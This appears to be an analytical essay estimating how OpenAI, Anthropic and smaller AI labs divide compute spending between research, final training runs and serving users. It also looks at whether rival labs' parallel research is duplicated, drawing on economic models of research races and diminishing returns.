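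The best guide to OpenAI's spending in 2026 is its growth rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Extrapolating that rate would put the 2026 bill at $49 billion. Spending grew more slowly from 2024 to 2025, by 2.4-fold, and extrapolating from that rate would give $39 billion.

### Anthropic in 2025

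In December 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, at 40%. Epoch AI inferred that the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, paid for inference. That would leave $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

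Anthropic's later filings show that the compute total was somewhat too low. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from a market research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.585 billion for 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the revenue per dollar of compute in that quarter as both 67 and 69 cents. At either rate, compute cost about $3 billion. Adding the $4.4 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months gives about $7.4 billion for the year, $600 million more than the reported training and inference costs combined.

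Research took between 55% and 64% of the total, depending on whether none or all of the extra money was for research. The 60% in the table is in the middle of that range.

### What Anthropic's prospectus separates

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The first amendment to the prospectus added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.863 billion, more than in the entire first half. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute expense was 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the second quarter.

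This expense combines research and serving, so dividing revenue by it doesn't give a gross margin, as Sacra warns. But the prospectus seems to contain enough information for a rough split. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the first-half expense went to research and development and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

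A reported margin allows a more exact calculation. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a figure of 85%. If that is the margin on serving paying customers, and if it applies to the first half of 2026, then serving them cost 15% of $16.286 billion in revenue, or $2.44 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, which leaves 73% for everything else. In general,

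share left for other uses = 1 − (1 − serving margin) × revenue ÷ compute spending.

The result fits both Downing's "less than a third" and the figure of at least 73% that Gan reports for one frontier lab. All three figures may come from the same passage in the prospectus, so they may not independently confirm one another.

The calculation is very sensitive to the margin, as the table shows.

| Serving margin | Cost of serving, first half | Left for other uses, first half | Share left, first half | Share left, third quarter |
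|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 73% | 74% |
| 75% | $4.1 billion | $4.9 billion | 54% | 57% |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% | 31% |
| 45% | $9.0 billion | nothing | 0% | 5% |

Changing the margin by 10 percentage points changes the first-half share by 18 points. If the 85% figure leaves out some of the cost of serving customers, research received much less than the headline figure.

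Very low margins are easy to rule out. Before the prospectus became public, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. At that margin, direct costs would have been $6.5 billion, or 56% of the $11.6 billion in revenue, but Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on all its compute that quarter, including compute for research. PitchBook's estimate could be correct only if Anthropic had large direct costs besides compute and did almost no research.

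The estimate for the third quarter is less certain than the one for the first half. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin that quarter mainly on $5 billion of costlier short-term compute. If it used much of that compute to serve customers, the serving margin probably fell too. At a serving margin of 75%, research could have received at most 57%.

### Why the split depends on accounting

Free users are probably the largest source of error, because a lab can record the cost of answering them as a direct cost of its service, as marketing or as research. Suppose a lab with $10 billion of revenue spends $2 billion on compute for paying customers, $2 billion on compute for free users and $4 billion on compute for research. If it records the cost of free users as marketing, its gross margin is 80%. An analyst working backward from that margin might count the other $6 billion of the $8 billion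 compute bill, or 75%, as research, when the true share is 50%.

Anthropic's 73% could contain an error of this kind. If serving free users and employees' office work cost half as much as serving paying customers, research's share would fall to 59%. The error should be smaller for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, while most of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users pay nothing.

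Cloud partners also run the labs' models. The $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2024 presumably excludes what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's spending was significant but perhaps less than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue. If Microsoft spent $900 million, half as much as OpenAI, then OpenAI's $5 billion of research would be 65% of the combined spending on research and inference instead of 74%. Microsoft's spending is relevant to how people use OpenAI's models, but not to how OpenAI uses the compute it controls.

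Payments to partners can distort the split in the other direction. When a lab sells its models through a cloud company, the partner may keep part of the price. If the lab counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the partner's share as a direct cost, its gross margin falls without any increase in compute. Epoch AI's figure of $2.7 billion for Anthropic's inference in 2025 includes all direct costs. If $500 million of that went to partners and card companies, inference would be $2.2 billion and research would be 65% of compute spending.

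OpenAI's payments to Microsoft raise a similar problem, because they can include a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for chips. A 20% share, for example, would account for $2.6 billion of the roughly $17 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. Treating the whole payment as rent would then overstate what OpenAI spent on Microsoft's chips by nearly a fifth. The payment also leaves out chips that OpenAI rents from other companies.

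The last difficulty is classifying inference inside the lab. An AI agent that writes the code for an experiment is doing research, and the same model drafting an employee's email is not, but the lab may record both as internal use or as research. Anthropic has started to publish some evidence, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs.

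In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of the compute that Anthropic used for research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took 73% of all compute, AI-driven research took about 9% of the total. Excluding it would still leave research at 64%, so counting AI-driven work as research can't explain why the research share is so high.

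Better records could settle most of these questions. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each lab log every job on its chips, recording how much processing time the job used and whether it was research, inference for outsiders, inference for staff or monitoring. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. They include a made-up sample disclosure in which 66% of compute goes to capabilities research, which is close to the estimates for Anthropic.

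### SpaceX's AI business

SpaceX recently posted its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. But much of that business is renting chips to other labs, so we can infer little from the profit about SpaceXAI's own balance between research and serving users.

Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic's rental agreement with SpaceX runs until May 2029, though either side can cancel it. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, the rent equals 38% of Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter of 2026.

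Google's and Meta's labs are also hard to separate from the rest of each company, so the estimate of the five developers' research share relies mainly on evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's share could be lower than Anthropic's because its models serve a very large number of people. Meta's could be higher because its lab has fewer outside customers.

### Is most AI compute now for inference?

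Serving users took 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and 40–50% at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. These figures seem to contradict the claim, often made by consultancies and companies that sell AI hardware, that inference has overtaken training and now takes most of the world's AI compute.

But the claims usually concern the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if half of that went to research, OpenAI's research used at most 7.5% of the world's total. The claims also cover work such as ranking posts and choosing ads.

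A rough calculation shows how both can be right. Assume that the five frontier developers use 38% of the world's compute and devote 53% of it to research, as OpenAI and Anthropic together did in 2025. Their research then takes 20% of the world's compute and their serving 18%. For inference to reach two-thirds of the world's compute, 79% of the compute outside the five labs would have to run inference. To pass half, 52% would be enough. Neither figure is implausible, so we can infer almost nothing about how frontier labs divide their compute from a claim that inference takes most of the world's.

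Definitions widen the gap further. Suppose a lab spends 60% of its compute on research and 40% on serving users, and a third of the research compute runs models to generate data or to let them practice. Inference then takes 60% of the lab's compute, with 20% in research and 40% in serving. The lab could truthfully say that most of its compute goes to inference and also that most of it goes to research.

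Multiplying total AI spending by an industry-wide training share is a poor way to estimate spending on frontier research. The estimate would include training by companies far from the frontier and leave out much of the inference that frontier research requires. A company that sells inference chips also has a commercial interest in reporting a high share for inference, which is a reason to look for the data behind its figure.

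### Is research's part falling?

The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research almost certainly fell between 2024 and 2025, from about 74% to 50–60%. Revenue grew 3.5-fold while compute spending grew only 2.4-fold, and more revenue generally means more compute used to serve users.

The other figures through 2025 fit the same pattern. Z.ai earned 14 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and had a research share of 95%. MiniMax earned 29 cents and had a share of 79%. Across OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2025, in that order, revenue rose from 54 to 80 cents per dollar of compute and the research share fell from 74% to about half. These are only five cases, but they suggest that labs start out using almost all their compute for research and devote more of it to customers as their business grows.

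Anthropic in 2026 is an exception to this pattern. It earned $1.82 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first half of the year, more than twice OpenAI's ratio in 2025, yet research may have taken up to 73% of that spending. A research share that high would require a much higher serving margin than the 40% reported for 2025. At 40%, serving would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. The margin must therefore have risen, whether because Anthropic served its models more efficiently or because customers paid more for the compute they used.

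How far Anthropic's research share rose is uncertain because the 40% and 85% figures may not measure the same thing. If the older figure included free users and partners' fees and the newer one doesn't, part of the apparent increase in research from 60% to 73% comes from the change in definition. The safer conclusion is that the research share didn't clearly fall. At a constant 85% margin, the share left after serving paying customers would have shown little trend, at 79% in the first quarter of 2026, 69% in the second and 74% in the third.

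Research spending has risen in every case. OpenAI's rose by roughly 60% in 2025, even though research made up a smaller share of its bill. Its research spending would shrink in 2026 only if that share fell to about a fifth if the bill is $39 billion, or a sixth if it is $49 billion. Such a large drop in one year seems unlikely, though OpenAI could decide to put nearly all its new capacity into serving users.

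Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026 and had $33.2 billion in revenue. At an 85% margin, up to $13.8 billion of the compute spending was left for research, more than three times the $4.1 billion spent on research in all of 2025. At a 75% margin, up to $10.5 billion was left. Spending on uses other than serving exceeded the 2025 research total unless the margin averaged less than about 56%. Even after a generous allowance for free users, research spending almost certainly grew.

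Anthropic's compute spending rose by 78% from the second to the third quarter, but the amount of compute it bought may have grown by less. About half of the third-quarter expense was for costlier short-term capacity. If that capacity cost 50% more than the rest, for example, the amount of compute grew by about 48%.

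## What research compute is spent on

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about half of their compute for research in 2025, but most research compute doesn't train the models that people use. Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute went to final training runs at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese labs.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
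| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

### How reliable the shares are

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is based on press reports and on the assumption that the company spread part of its research cost over two years. Final runs took 12% of research compute if the company didn't spread that cost at all, and 7% if it spread it over four years.

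The cost of the final runs is less certain, because most of it probably comes from a single model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI combined estimates of that run's size (40,000–100,000 H100 chips), length (90–165 days) and price ($1.50–3 per chip-hour). Values near the middle, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2.10, give about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million, or 3% of OpenAI's research compute spending, and the highest give nearly $1.2 billion, or 24%. The share spent on final runs is therefore quite uncertain, but it would still be a minority.

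For MiniMax and Z.ai, the research totals come from the companies' listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train each released model, and converted the operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most of these models, Denain and Wu assumed a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If a lab gets 25% of that speed and pays $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Labs pay for training months before a release, so they matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

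For Z.ai, the main uncertainty comes from the assumed speed and price. Denain and Wu use 15–35% of peak speed for most training and $1.50–3 per chip-hour, which makes the highest cost estimate nearly five times the lowest. Z.ai's research total also excludes hardware the company owns, so the true share is probably a little lower than 12%.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share of compute spent on final runs to about 12%, but the research total still includes video experiments. If Hailuo took a third of MiniMax's research compute, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would be about 18% of the rest.

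MiniMax's full-year research total of $141 million may also be too low. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts the lab's research compute at $142 million for just the first nine months of 2025. The 23% is therefore probably too high.

### Where the rest goes

Between three-quarters and nine-tenths of research compute is spent on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu name the main kinds of such work but have no figures for how much compute each one uses.

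Some research compute is used for small experiments. Because most ideas fail, researchers first test them on a small model, which takes little compute, and then repeat the promising ones at larger scales. Before a big run, labs also do derisking runs to check that the chosen methods still work together when the model is large.

These experiments can now be as large as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site at the end of 2025 could repeat that run more than 20 times a month. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do so more than 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

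Generating synthetic data also takes compute, and it makes it less clear what counts as part of the final run. A lab might train a large model only to write training data for a smaller one that it then releases. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the large model's training should count toward the small one's. If it does, final runs take a larger share of research compute than the table shows.

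Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning in the final run when it is part of training a released model, and outside it when researchers use it to test a method or to train a model they never release. Reinforcement learning is expensive for the number of operations it performs because it consists largely of inference, which runs chips further below their peak speed than other training does. Denain and Wu put its speed at 5–20% of peak in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning at least twice as expensive.

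All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, since jobs fail, wait for one another or need debugging. For example, if final runs achieved 35% of peak speed and everything else achieved 15%, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would perform about a fifth of the operations.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Every earlier GPT generation had used far more compute than the one before.

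AI models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In post-training, developers improve how it behaves and solves problems, partly through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with these methods could match the performance of earlier models with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

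Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, pre-training would cost $20 million for the same performance, and post-training would still cost $2 million. The real GPT-4.5 probably cost more than the example, since Epoch AI expects that it cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, and the result might have been better still. But post-training a large model takes high-quality tasks for it to practice on and many experiments, each more expensive than on a small model. OpenAI also had little time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as "a big disaster" because it seemed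 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the old trend. If the chips ran at 35% of peak speed and cost $2 per hour each, that would have cost about $1.6 billion, a fifth of OpenAI's spending on research compute for the year.

OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose by around 60% in 2025, from about $5 billion to an estimated $8 billion. In September 2025, Epoch AI had expected it to reach $9 billion. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $390 million, GPT-5's very likely cost less, which would be under 5% of the $8 billion. The cost of the flagship model's final run is therefore a poor guide to changes in OpenAI's research spending, because it very likely fell while the total rose.

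### What happened with later models

Epoch AI predicted that the drop would be temporary, because expanding post-training took little extra compute only while post-training was small. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one. Multiplying post-training by ten only raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training tenfold every four months, so all three increases would take a year.

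OpenAI returned to large pre-training runs. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, the company's president, told Kantrowitz that a model known internally as Spud was a newly pre-trained base containing about two years of research. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. An OpenAI research executive said these chips were used for pre-training, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. The prediction about GPT-6 was therefore right.

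The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If they were GB200s, the 100,000 chips provide about 250,000 H100e. That is 2.5 to 6 times the compute of the cluster that Epoch AI thinks trained GPT-4.5, but only about a seventh of the compute OpenAI already had at the end of 2025.

The length of Astra's pre-training run is not public, so its cost is a guess. If the run lasted as long as GPT-4.5's (90–165 days) and OpenAI paid the 2025 contract price of $3.30–3.96 per chip-hour, pre-training on 100,000 chips would have cost $0.7–1.6 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for research, Astra's pre-training took 3–6% of the year's research compute. Even if post-training doubled the cost, the share would be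 about the same as in 2024 or lower.

The cost of one training run is a poor measure of both the level and the growth of frontier spending. It leaves out roughly nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to the budget. Multiplying it by ten is not a reliable correction, because the one-tenth share comes from a single year in which one unusually large run accounted for most of the training compute counted in that share.

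### Which research moves the frontier

Counting all research compute overstates how much spending advances the capability frontier, because some of that compute is used for work that doesn't make the best general models more capable. There is little evidence on how much, and most of it covers final training runs rather than experiments, which cost far more.

Video is the best-documented case. It used about 40% of MiniMax's compute for final runs, but MiniMax is a small company that earns a third of its revenue from video. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations to train its video model Sora Turbo. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $2 million to $225 million, less than 5% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. This excludes the experiments behind Sora, whose cost is unknown.

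OpenAI has since stopped offering video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz that Sora belonged to a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and that pursuing both was very hard with limited compute. He expected some of the Sora research to continue in robotics. OpenAI kept image generation because it uses the same underlying design as the GPT models, so there may be no separate image budget to subtract. His account suggests that side projects are among the first things OpenAI cuts when compute is scarce. If so, their share of its research has probably fallen.

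Cheaper versions of existing models seem to need little compute for their final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini took 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations to train, compared with 1–5 × 10²⁵ for the full GPT-4o. But a model trained with less compute can still be at the frontier. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and was the better model, and the methods that reduced its training compute were themselves an advance.

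Product work is even harder to separate. Epoch AI groups together several updates of GPT-4o, including versions that could search the web, generate images or operate a computer, and assumes that they took between 1% and 100% as much compute as GPT-4o itself. The range is that wide mostly because there is little evidence. What counts as product work can also change over time. Operating a computer was an add-on to GPT-4o, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as one of the new model's main advances.

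Safety research may also take a large share of research compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gives no figure.

Frontier developers also spend part of their research compute on catching up with one another. Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had concentrated on programming contests and fallen behind on real companies' messy code. From about the middle of 2025, a team worked on closing that gap with new training data and practice tasks, and Brockman considered OpenAI level with its competitors by the time of the interview. This work improved OpenAI's models but did not necessarily extend what the best model from any developer could do. There is no public figure for the cost.

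Comparing leaders with followers doesn't give a clear measure of catch-up work. A lab that can learn from others which methods work should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's higher share may come mostly from its video model. Both labs still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes this as a sign that borrowing ideas from the leaders hasn't removed the need to experiment.

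## Whether rival labs' parallel work is wasted

Each frontier developer pays for its own experiments and keeps most of the results to itself, so some research compute must go to rediscovering what a rival already knows. The more the labs' work overlaps, the more their combined research budget overstates how much the money advances the frontier.

In the worst case, the four smaller labs only repeat what the largest, OpenAI, does. OpenAI had about 1.74 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that the five developers used at the end of 2025. If every lab gives the same share of its compute to research, only 28% of the research compute would produce anything new in this case. With no overlap, the figure would be 100%.

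### When parallel projects pay

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it had to decide how many competing designs to develop at once. Nelson (1959) modeled that decision mathematically in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

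AI research has the first two features. It has the third for small experiments but not for the largest training runs, so Nelson's reasoning supports testing many ideas at small scale more than having five labs each train a flagship model. But *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* allows that it may sometimes make sense to develop several complete systems, test them all and put only the best into production.

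The benefit of parallel work depends on how different the projects are. Suppose three labs each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one succeeds 66% of the time. If they all try exactly the same thing, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 30%. The second and third labs then add only a check on the first lab's result.

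Real attempts fall somewhere in between. If there is an even chance that the three labs are all testing the same idea, the overall chance of success is 48%. A lab that doesn't know what its rivals are testing can't tell whether its own attempt adds much.

### Why races lead to overspending

Labs can also spend too much when their attempts are independent. Loury modeled research as a race in which only the first firm to innovate gets the reward in *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), and Lee and Wilde took up this setup in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980).

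As a simplified example, suppose several labs are racing to make a discovery worth $10 billion. Each attempt costs $1.5 billion and has an independent 30% chance of success. If more than one lab succeeds, each successful lab is equally likely to have been first.

| Labs in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value the last lab adds | Each lab's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
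| 2 | 51% | $2.10 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 3 | 66% | $1.47 billion | $2.19 billion |
| 4 | 76% | $1.03 billion | $1.90 billion |
| 5 | 83% | $0.72 billion | $1.66 billion |
| 6 | 88% | $0.50 billion | $1.47 billion |

The third lab adds slightly less value than its attempt costs, so two labs would be best. But each lab enters if its own expected winnings exceed the $1.5 billion cost of an attempt, and they do until a sixth lab joins. Five labs therefore enter and spend $7.5 billion, instead of the $3 billion that two would spend. The later entrants expect to profit mainly because they might take a prize that another lab would otherwise have won.

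*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* comes to a similar conclusion with a simple probability model. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competition can produce too much of it. Total research can be excessive even if each firm does less than would be ideal, because too many firms enter.

Races can also affect which projects firms choose. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competition in research can lead firms to work too fast and take too few risks. If AI labs behave this way, they will crowd into the approaches that seem most likely to work soon, and their attempts will be less independent than you would expect from the number of labs.

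In these models, spending can be wasteful for society and still advance the frontier. In the example, the three extra labs cost more than they are worth, but they raise the chance of a discovery from 51% to 83%. A forecast of how fast AI will improve should therefore count most of their work.

The conclusion about overspending also depends on who benefits from a discovery. If the discovery is worth $30 billion to society but the winner still gets only $10 billion, even the sixth attempt is worth slightly more than it costs, so six labs should enter, but only five do. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) weighed this effect and the knowledge that researchers pass on to their successors against duplication and firms taking over one another's profits. They concluded that economies usually spend too little on research, and overspend only if duplication is extremely strong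 and interest rates are very high.

AI labs aren't in a pure winner-take-all race, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions from similar products. A lab that comes second can still sell products based on what it has learned, so it has a good commercial reason to repeat a rival's work even when doing so produces no new knowledge.

### The duplication exponent

Growth economists describe diminishing returns to research with a single number. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified an earlier model whose prediction about the effect of scale didn't fit the record of industrialized countries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the resulting equation as

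growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how the rate of progress responds when more people work on a problem at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by about 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

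Economists call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams give the example of two researchers who unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing. They also count deliberate duplication, as when companies race to produce a more powerful computer chip.

In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be representative. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labor.

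The best estimate for software comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value is probably between about 0.23 and 0.55. Their estimate of β was 0.48, so each doubling of the program's efficiency slows later progress by 28% unless effort increases.

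*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the Stockfish result to estimate the return to spending. Not all extra spending becomes extra research labor, so *GATE* multiplies the Stockfish estimate of 0.4 by 0.35, which gives 0.14. It describes the 0.4 as a return to human labor, but the chess data are counts of tests, so the estimate may apply better to experiments than to staff.

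*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a much higher value of 0.75. It cites work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication is due to a decline in average researcher ability as a field grows, because the most able people tend to go into research first.

| Source | What it covers | λ | Extra progress from doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Money spent on software research | 0.14 | 10% |
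| Sequeira and Neves | Average of published estimates | 0.2 | 15% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Tests of a chess program | 0.39 | 31% |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Research effort in general | 0.75 | 68% |

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. That is near the middle of this range, but the range is too wide to give the assumption much support.

### Why the exponent can't show how much labs duplicate

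The chess estimate comes from Stockfish, a single open project. Its developers share their code and a testing system, so they have much less reason than rival labs to repeat one another's work. Doubling the number of tests still increased progress by only about a third. Diminishing returns can arise inside one cooperative project, for example because people test the most promising ideas first. So a low λ in AI would not show that secrecy between labs caused it, or that merging the labs would raise it.

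Estimating λ for AI directly is even harder because efficiency, staff and the supply of chips have all been growing at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect the available figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, depending on the estimate and on how much of the training process it covers. Staff at frontier labs has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the stock of AI chips by a factor of 3.3.

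If staff account for a third of research spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and compute accounts for the rest, total research effort grows about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency then grows one to two times as fast as effort. In the Jones equation, when both grow steadily, this ratio equals λ divided by β. The ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.9 or both 0.3, so we can calculate the ratio of the two exponents from the growth rates, but not how much duplication there is.

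Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem with data on US productivity. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling the two exponents apart. For computer vision, where they had only an average rate of progress, their 90% range for λ ran from 0.29 to 6.02. Doubling research effort would speed up progress by 22% at the low end of that range and multiply its rate by more than 60 at the high end.

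*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a different equation to five decades of AI research, with an exponent of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labor. With those exponents, doubling compute alone raises output by 15%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The second result doesn't rule out duplicated work, because the equation requires the exponents to add up to one.

Even the estimate of the ratio of λ to β may be wrong for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers improved their methods while compute was growing rapidly. Some apparent improvements in software may have been possible only because of the extra compute, in which case the estimated return to research is too high. The number of researchers is also a rough measure of effort, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

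AI systems that do research could also change λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that λ would probably be closer to 1 for them, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But identical copies may have the same ideas, and then their work would be more like the three identical attempts than the three independent ones. The copies would also need compute for their experiments, so each one added without more compute would help less than the one before.

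### Signs of duplication in AI

Reasoning models are the clearest case of near-simultaneous work. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic and xAI followed in February. At least five labs had paid to develop similar abilities, and they released them within about five months of each other.

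Two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, came even closer together, both presenting reasoning models on January 20, 2025. Both had found they could get good results by rewarding correct final answers, without more elaborate methods such as searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search without success.

Simultaneous discovery is common when researchers share the same background knowledge. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that if scientific problems are "in the air", their solutions are too. On this view, removing any one lab would have delayed reasoning models only by months. But the other labs knew from September 2024 that the approach worked, so their speed afterwards doesn't show how soon they would have developed reasoning models without OpenAI.

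Leading models also have similar designs. Nearly all are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has an architecture very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. These similarities are weak evidence of waste, though, since a lab that copies a design avoids paying to discover it. Labs duplicate work only if several of them reach the same design through their own experiments.

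Large training runs are easier to count. Epoch AI found that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. At 25% of an H100's peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million, so 30 of them would cost nearly $7 billion. Some of these models replace earlier ones from the same lab, so fewer than 30 of the runs would merely repeat a rival's work.

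Even if all the repetition in final training runs were waste, it would use only a small share of the labs' research compute. Suppose five labs have equal research compute, each spends a tenth of it on final runs, and four of the five runs are redundant. Eliminating those four would save 8% of the labs' combined research compute. Most of the possible waste is in the experiments, which use the other nine-tenths.

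Secrecy makes labs likely to repeat each other's experiments, and it also hides how often they do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and details of its training method, partly because of competition. Labs have even less reason to publish failures. If one lab finds that an idea doesn't work and doesn't say so, the other four may each spend money testing it.

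### Signs of useful variety

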